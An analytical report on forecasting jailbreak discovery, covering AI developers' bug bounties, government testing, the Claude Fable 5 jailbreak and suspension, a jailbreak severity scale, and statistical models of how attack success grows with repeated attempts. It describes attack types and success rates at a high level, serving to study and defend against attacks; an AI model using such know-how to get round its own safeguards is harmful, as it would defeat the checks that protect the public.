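In a January 2026 paper, Anthropic compared four later versions of the defence. One, described as last-generation, uses separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The "exchange" version uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The production version replaces that first classifier with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

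The paper counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that pass on more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. More attacks meet this threshold than the stricter one for a universal jailbreak.

| Version | Model guarded | Queries by testers | High-risk finds | Queries per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
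| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The production version's lead rests on one find in 198,000 queries, although the trend looks steady. At the last-generation version's rate, testers would have made 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Together, the three newer versions had eight finds in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the last-generation version, a gap that large would appear about one time in twenty. The newer classifiers are probably harder to break, but there isn't enough evidence to rank them against each other.

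The hours that successful testers reported show even less of a pattern. Four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation version took an average of 27 hours, and the only one for the exchange version took 100. High-risk finds took an average of 33 hours against the two-stage version, and the only one against the production version took 30. No bounty tester got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty captured only some of the finds, as happens with software.

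Anthropic gives total testing hours only for the production version, an estimated 1,736, which is about 114 queries an hour. If testers worked at the same pace on the last-generation version, they made a high-risk find about every 470 hours. The 2024 bounty had a similar rate at a similar threshold, with nine reports on more than six of ten questions in 4,720 hours, or about one every 520 hours. At the 2024 rate, testers would have made about three high-risk finds in the production version, but they made one.

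Forecasters can therefore use near misses, which are frequent enough to estimate a rate from, while universal jailbreaks are not. The weak step is inferring the rate of universal jailbreaks from the rate of near misses. In the last-generation version, four of the thirteen high-risk finds were universal jailbreaks, but the ratio in any other version is unknown.

### Anthropic's standing bounty

The bounty became continuous in May 2025. Until 18 May, Anthropic (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May it moved the testers to the newly launched Claude Opus 4. By then the testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and Anthropic said it had fixes for them.

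FAR.AI, an outside tester, also found a universal jailbreak of Opus 4's safeguards in a six-hour test, according to *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch. The winners of the public challenge had needed much longer, but FAR.AI's staff test models professionally and were attacking a different version of the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists continuous assessment of the safeguards as one aim of the standing programme. According to a 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic now pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people have been active in an average month since May 2025. The report does not give the number of jailbreaks they found, and it omits some details for safety reasons. Claude Fable 5 later had its own bounty.

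The same risk report comes close to testing a forecast Anthropic made in May 2025, that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would allow for 18 to 36 such days over six months, and Anthropic knows of none. However, it counts a jailbreak as publicly known only if an ordinary internet search would turn it up, so the result reveals little about what skilled people had found and kept to themselves.

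Anthropic had also forecast that it would fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but those found through its bounty and by outside testers took longer than it had hoped.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) had nearly the same terms, but the jailbreak also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

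| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, ongoing | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to the company's desktop coding app. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives the testing dates. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the prize for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

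Participants had to sign a secrecy agreement and either apply or be on OpenAI's list of trusted testers. The announcements do not include how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. The doubled prize could mean that nobody had claimed the old one, or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted more reports. Because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone claimed the prize, it does not give them even the rough lower limit on cost that an unclaimed software bounty would.

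The programme rules would limit the data even if OpenAI published everything. In the first three programmes, the main prize went only to the first universal jailbreak, so each could produce little more than one waiting time. Anthropic's standing bounty pays for every new universal jailbreak, so it is better suited to producing a curve of discoveries over time.

### The UK institute's timings

The time UK AI Security Institute experts took to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to just over 7 hours between models released six months apart. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

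The ratio is less informative than it looks, because the 10 minutes mostly measure how long it takes to apply a publicly known jailbreak, while the 7 hours include discovering a new one. The times could differ this much between a model with a well-known weakness and a model without one, even if new jailbreaks were equally hard to find in both.

Two timings are also too few to establish which curve the times follow, so the data don't support extrapolating the 40-fold rise. Another such rise over the next six months would bring the time to nearly 300 hours, and one more after that would bring it to about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work for one person. Davies's figure of 5 hours for biological misuse is already lower than the second timing, although he may have been referring to a different model.

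Davies also reported that capability explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the gains in resistance to companies' work on their safeguards. Forecasters therefore can't predict the next model's resistance from its general abilities, and would need to know what the developer had changed in its defences. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it may hold a longer data series than it has published.

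### Why nobody can fit a curve to these data yet

These are among the few published jailbreak figures that measure effort, but they cover hardly any events. With one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from one every 660 hours to one every 146,000 hours. Even six months of regular vulnerability discoveries in Firefox 3.0 were too few to determine the logistic curve's ceiling.

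More events would help only if researchers knew when each one happened. To plot a discovery curve against effort, they need the total hours everyone had spent by the time of each find. Anthropic mostly publishes the successful person's hours, averaged over several finds. Its usage logs could presumably provide the missing data, but secrecy agreements keep most submissions to both companies' bounties private.

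Anthropic also keeps changing the system that bounty participants attack. It trains its classifiers on what participants try, and has altered them repeatedly since May 2025 to make them stronger or cheaper to run. Anthropic notes that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also remove others that nobody has found. A software patch normally removes one flaw without changing the rest of the discovery curve. Each change to the classifiers could start a new curve, and the production version's curve included one high-risk find when Anthropic published.

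## Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

Few of the jailbreaks found in the bounties have public dates, but the history of Claude Fable 5 is better documented. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026 with strong claims about its safeguards. By Friday evening the company was taking it offline to comply with a US government order prompted by a jailbreak.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's hacking safeguards would therefore give anyone who had it roughly the same hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

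### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also gave the classifiers a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, so they blocked more harmless requests. When they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Fortune (2026), early data showed that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

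The external bounty accounted for more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, puts the total at thousands of hours over several weeks, by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already deployed.

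Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, quotes the company as expecting that adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks would be motivated to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find and to catch successful attacks by monitoring use. It started keeping customers' data for 30 days to support this monitoring.

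This is hard to test as a forecast because it includes no rate or date. It would have been consistent with a universal jailbreak in the first week or with none in the first year.

### Three days of public use

The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker who specialises in AI claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. Talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating the separate classifier that blocks high-risk subjects. The claim rests on the hacker's own post, which is not enough evidence to count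 it as a serious jailbreak.

Amazon's report had much larger consequences. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios's sources said the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

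The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and Axios's sources describe the same finding very differently. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, which the company called minor and already known, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the output was unremarkable, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows which code contains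 it.

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

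The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique and shows little about how the classifier handles others. It is also a rate per attempt, so someone who keeps trying has a much better chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, it matters more than the rate.

The fix also made the model less useful for ordinary coding and debugging, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often. Anthropic does not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the restrictions in the first release. A developer can almost always reduce the number of jailbreaks by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, so a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier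 has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The suspension also makes the discovery curve harder to interpret. On 30 June, three weeks after launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the first three days of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge either.

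### Zero, one or eleven

On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the bug bounty company 0DIN published a much higher count. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole catalogue of them against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that eleven known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. From the same catalogue, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, which Hall's post recommends, so the company benefits when readers believe that every model is vulnerable.

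The number of jailbreaks in Fable 5's first week therefore depends on the definition.

| What counts as a jailbreak | Number by 12 June | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 0 | Anthropic |
| A bypass that the developer examined and confirmed | 1 | Anthropic, on Amazon's report |
| Any technique in 0DIN's catalogue that still worked | 11 | Hall |

The count of one jailbreak is the least certain figure. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentions several potential jailbreaks that people had disclosed to it, and dismisses them all as harmless or minor. It describes only Amazon's in any detail, so the count covers only the jailbreak that became important enough to explain. Based on that jailbreak, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert's blog Schneier on Security, says that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within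 days. Anthropic maintains that the same bypass reached only into the safety margin.

The time from launch to the first jailbreak also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. It was a few hours for a technique in 0DIN's catalogue and at most two or three days for Amazon's bypass. As of 12 June, the time to a universal jailbreak was known only to be longer than three days.

People had discovered all eleven techniques behind Hall's figure before Fable 5 existed. 0DIN only checked which ones still worked, which Hall says took no new research. 0DIN's results therefore add nothing to a curve of new discoveries since launch, but they start a curve of working jailbreaks at eleven. The curve fitted to Firefox 3.0 had a similar head start.

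Eleven is a usable starting value for the logistic formula, but a forecast would also depend on how the count rises afterwards. Hall called eleven a floor because the suspension had cut the testing short, and he expected the number to rise once 0DIN's researchers could use the model again.

The fall from 130 to 91 to 11 is probably real but hard to interpret. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, what each technique made the model do, or how many times 0DIN tried each one. Developers can also train new models to resist the techniques in a catalogue, so the count could fall even if new techniques are no harder to find.

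Hall also blames the suspension on the hacker's public post, but Axios and Anthropic, which were closer to the events, both trace it to Amazon's report.

### An academic test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

An academic study from the same month, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested the two models on a fixed set of 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from misinformation to malware. It used a stricter check on what counted as success. A separate AI model without safeguards carried out the attacks, with no human expert involved. Franco later added Fable 5.1, the successor that Anthropic released in September, and had the results for all three models judged in the same way.

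Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed the answer was harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that passed this test.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, which learns from the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| A single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
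| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| First two types combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against every type of attack, which agrees with 0DIN's ranking, but the size of the improvement varied. Successes fell by a factof nearly five with fixed templates and seven with a single message, but only 1.7 with adaptive search. 0DIN's count fell by a factor of eight between the same two models. If 0DIN's catalogue behaves like Franco's fixed attacks, which seems likely, it overstates how much harder Fable 5 is to break for an attacker who adapts.

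Much of the remaining improvement came from Fable 5 not answering. It replied to 56 per cent of the adaptive attempts, compared with 91 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the attack succeeded about equally often, 9.7 per cent of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. These figures don't show how many of the unanswered attempts were due to the classifiers rather than the model's own training.

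Franco's total of 620 for Fable 5 counts harmful answers rather than jailbreaks, and one technique may have produced hundreds of them. Fable 5's weakness was mostly in subjects such as misinformation. Requests for help with writing exploits or ransomware, the kind of misuse the government was worried about, almost never succeeded.

The counts also depend heavily on the judge. Another type of attack repeatedly rewrites one prompt. Its own scorer flagged about 2,150 successes against Opus 4.8, nearly half of all attempts, but the panel confirmed only 333, less than 8 per cent of attempts. Against Fable 5, the scorer flagged about 600 and the panel confirmed 177, although Franco ran that attack on only about half of the subject areas. The judges on the panel also disagreed widely. One rated 20 per cent of the candidate answers as harmful, while the other four rated between 58 and 67 per cent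 as harmful.

Fable 5.1 interrupted the steady improvement that Hall describes, giving harmful answers about three times as often as Fable 5. Part of the difference may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used in the later round. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports a decline. Without a system prompt or the extra production safeguards, the new model gave harmless responses to 94.7 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 96.9 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers also found the underlying model somewhat more easily swayed by framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Extending the trend from Opus 4.7 through Fable 5 would therefore have given the wrong forecast for Fable 5.1, at least for ordinary harmful content.

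### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the disagreement over the first week is about severity. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which is meant to settle such disputes and which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

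| Axis | Question | What scores zero | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing that existing tools don't already provide | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
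| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | No example in the draft | Little effort and little skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain scores zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0, however widely known or easy to use the technique is. Otherwise, the sum gives a minimum level. Anthropic may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

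On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. If Axios's sources were right that it exposed abilities that threaten national security, it would score much higher. The scale narrows the dispute to what an attacker could already do with other tools, but it doesn't settle who measures that. Hall didn't publish enough to score any of 0DIN's eleven.

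A forecaster could choose a level on the scale, such as CJS-3, and record the date of the first jailbreak that reaches it. But a jailbreak's level can change without a new discovery. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A universal, expert-level jailbreak that takes great skill to use and that its finder has reported in confidence might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. If someone leaks it, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 13. The count of severe jailbreaks would then rise on the day of the leak, perhaps months after the discovery.

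Improvements in other tools, by contrast, lower a jailbreak's score, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. A falling score makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond today, but for a discovery curve it would be better to score each jailbreak only once, on the date it was reported. Capability gain and breadth best reflect how badly the safeguards failed, so it would also help to record them separately from the other two axes.

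The sum can also hide large differences. A public, easy technique with a modest capability gain could score 2 + 1 + 3 + 3, also 9. It would cause a stream of small problems, while the secret universal jailbreak would cause none until it leaked and could then be very serious. Assessors can raise the universal jailbreak's score at their discretion, but the count then depends on the judgement of the company whose model is under attack.

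### After the return

Alongside the redeployment, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock, and would start deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. The programme could eventually supply the dates needed for a discovery curve, but it would miss jailbreaks outside hacking, such as those for biology or fraud. Anthropic's September system card reports on contracted testers and an internal automated attacker, but doesn't give a count of submissions from the programme.

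By then Anthropic had changed what counted as a violation. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, as does Claude Opus 5. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Fable 5.1 would therefore be permitted to give much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June. Software has nothing quite like this, since a flaw that lets an intruder in is still a flaw after the vendor changes its policy.

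The change may also explain part of the drop in false alarms. Fable 5.1's classifiers block significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

Trajectory Labs, one of the contracted testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported eleven candidate breaks, the same number 0DIN counted for Fable 5 in a different kind of test. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one candidate was plainly permitted work and that the other ten used only answers the policy also allows. Six of those ten ended without a working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. None of the eleven was universal.

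The 74 hours of testing therefore produced eleven, ten, four or zero breaks, depending on what counts as a break. Anthropic's reasons for excluding each group are plausible, but an attacker would care only about the four working exploits, regardless of which model wrote which part. Testers got one of these every 18 or 19 hours on average. The count of zero universal jailbreaks is much less informative, because a 74-hour search can rule out only average search times below about 25 hours. The 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 ruled out averages below about 330 hours.

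Other tests of Fable 5.1 were more reassuring. The firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for two, both dual-use. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, which can call the model up to 400 times per task and receives a signal when it is blocked. These tests concern hacking, so they don't contradict Franco, whose requests covered a much wider range of harms.

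Anthropic states in the system card that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. For Fable 5, this is a weaker claim than the one it made in June. In Anthropic's own example, a critical jailbreak is universal, works on a highly capable model, and is easy to find and turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak known only to a few skilled people would probably not qualify, so the September statement doesn't rule out that someone has found one for Fable 5 since its return. The 30 June statement covered universal jailbreaks of every kind, but it came after only about three days of public use.

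## Forecasting success over many attempts from a few

Anthropic says its retrained classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. If an attacker can keep trying, a more useful figure is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer at least once in N attempts. Testers can measure this, but making thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so several research groups have tried to predict it from a small sample. Their work is the closest equivalent to a tested discovery curve for language models, with attempts instead of months on the horizontal axis.

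### A separate success chance for each request

If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the share still resisting after N attempts would be (1 − p)^N. In practice, some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own p. Their method, called SABER, assumes that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is

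p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here α and β set the shape of the distribution, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. It is unrelated to B, the logistic curve's ceiling. The average value of p is α/(α + β).

The share of requests still resisting after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

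share resisting = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

In terms of the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, this equals

Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)]

When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which gives

share resisting ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of requests that still haven't succeeded by 10^(−α). The exponent depends only on α because the requests left after many attempts are those with p close to zero, and α determines how many there are.

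For example, under Beta(1, 99) the average p is 1 per cent, and the exact formula for the share of requests that still resist after N attempts simplifies to 99/(99 + N). Attackers would have broken 50 per cent of the requests after 100 attempts on each, and 91 per cent after 1,000. If every request had a p of exactly 1 per cent, they would have broken 63 per cent after 100 attempts and nearly 100 per cent after 1,000. A test with one attempt per request would give the same 1 per cent success rate in both cases.

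The curves separate because attempts tend to succeed on the easy requests first, just as the easy flaws are found first in Brady and colleagues' argument. If a request's success probability per attempt, p, is drawn from Beta(1, 99) and N attempts have failed, the next attempt has an average chance of 1/(100 + N) of succeeding. This chance is 1 per cent at the start, 0.5 per cent after 100 failures and about 0.09 per cent after 1,000. For small p, the Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), which approaches Brady and colleagues' k/ε distribution as α approaches zero.

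### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues make n attempts on each request and count the successes. SABER then finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely, which allows for each count being a small sample. The obvious baseline instead treats the observed fraction of successes as the request's true p. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a p of zero, although a request with a p of 0.5 per cent would fail all 100 attempts 61 per cent of the time.

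The forecast then starts from the share of requests that resisted the n attempts:

share resisting after N = share resisting after n × (n/N)^α

One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini still failed on 16.7 per cent of requests after 200 attempts, and the fitted α was 0.37. The multiplier for 1,000 attempts is (200/1,000)^0.37, or 0.55, so the attack should still fail on about 9.2 per cent. The actual figure was 7.4 per cent.

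Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had two automatic judges score the answers, giving twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on every request to measure the true curve. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, predicted the success rate at 1,000, and repeated this five times. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve published errors average 1.66.) The table shows the results with one of the judges.

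| Attack | Model | Fitted α | True share broken after 1,000 attempts | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
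| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Single-attempt success rates would have been a poor way to rank the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini over repeated attempts. The fitted values imply that ADV-LLM succeeds on about 27 per cent of first attempts and text augmentation on about 15 per cent. Text augmentation overtakes ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt because its higher α means there are fewer requests on which it almost always fails.

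The errors are small partly because the attack broke more than 90 per cent of requests in eight of the twelve combinations, which left little room for large errors. For Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted that the attack would fail on 0.29 per cent of requests. That is about ten times the true share, but the error is only about a quarter of a point. SABER's forecast of the attack's success was too low in nine combinations, including the one with the largest error, 6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, which is more dangerous for a developer than forecasting too high.

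The Beta assumption fit reasonably well, passing statistical checks for nine combinations, with one borderline and two rejected. The combinations that fit poorly tended to have too many requests that succeed almost always or almost never. The forecasts for the two rejected combinations were still within 2.3 points.

The method also needs fairly little data. The mean error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 with 200. Using 40 of the requests instead of all 159 raised the error to 2.9. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α varied least with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests, so testers with a limited budget should probably add more requests before adding more attempts per request.

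All of this evidence comes from one benchmark and two fairly weak models. Feng and colleagues left out frontier models because of the cost and checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts. A developer forecasting success over a million attempts would have to extend the curve far beyond that range.

### When the power law breaks down

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100 per cent. Some requests may be unbreakable in practice, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues derive a version for this case, in which a fraction π of requests is never broken and the share broken levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult because a request with a p of one in 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts, so it looks like an unbreakable one. Similarly, the early Firefox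 3.0 data left the logistic curve's ceiling uncertain.

Success can also rise faster than the power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, look at the safest requests. Suppose that even the safest has a chance f of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. The share resisting after N attempts then cannot exceed (1 − f)^N, which eventually falls much faster than any power of N. Their general formula is

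share resisting ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN), where μ = −ln(1 − f)

and C and ν are constants. If f is zero, μ is also zero and the power law remains, with ν in the role of Feng and colleagues' α.

The table applies both changes to the Beta(1, 99) example. In the last row, every attempt has an additional, independent 0.1 per cent chance of success.

| Assumption | Broken after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
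|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| One request in five is unbreakable | 0.8% | 40% | 73% | 79% |
| Every request has an extra 0.1% chance | 1.1% | 55% | 97% | nearly 100% |

With 159 requests, the margin of error on the share broken after 100 attempts is about 8 points either way, so the first and third rows could easily give the same result at that point. By 1,000 attempts, 9 per cent of requests remain unbroken in one row and about 3 per cent in the other.

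Halder and colleagues tested open models from the Llama and OLMo families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. As the number of attempts increased, the success rate of harmful requests grew as a power law without an attack and exponentially under strong automated attacks. For the smallest Llama model, the safest requests got a safe answer almost every time without an attack and about 90 per cent of the time with one. At that rate, no more than 0.5 per cent of requests could get only safe answers in 50 attempts. An OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the power law even under attack.

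In a plain-language account published in June, Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They derive both shapes from a model of disordered magnets, in which a stronger jailbreak corresponds to a stronger magnetic field. They did not test how adding defences such as safety classifiers would change the curve.

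*Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) disputes both laws. It reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that the switch to exponential growth could come from the small size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request with a fixed p, and once only that request is left, its chance of surviving falls exponentially. In a set of 100 requests drawn from Beta(1, 99), the hardest would have a p of about one in 10,000, so the power law would stop holding after roughly 10,000 attempts even though the underlying distribution had not changed. If this explanation is right, forecasts that include the exponential term will be too pessimistic for the much wider range of requests that real users send.

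### Hazard curves from ten attempts

Survival analysis needs no assumption about the distribution of p. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied it to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Each model received 60 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and each prompt was repeated word for word until the model gave a harmful answer or had received it ten times.

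He estimates the share of prompts that have not succeeded after t attempts by multiplying the previous share by 1 − d/r at each attempt. Here d is the number of prompts that succeed on that attempt, r is the number that had not succeeded before it, and d/r is the hazard. Prompts that fail all ten times stay in the calculation, recorded as needing more than ten attempts.

| Model | Still resisting after 5 attempts | After 10 | Hazard |
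|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | Falling |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% | Largely constant |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% | Largely constant |

For Phi-3 Mini, 26 of the 60 prompts succeeded within the first five attempts, but only 5 of the remaining 34 succeeded in the next five. If the remaining prompts had kept succeeding at the same rate, about 32 per cent of the 60 would have had no success after ten attempts, compared with the 48 per cent observed.

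Topol suggests that the model's guardrails weaken during the early peak, and that resetting the conversation then might help. But his test already started a new conversation for every attempt, so nothing could carry over between attempts. Each prompt presumably had the same chance of success every time, and the hazard fell because the easy prompts dropped out of the group, which is the pattern SABER predicts.

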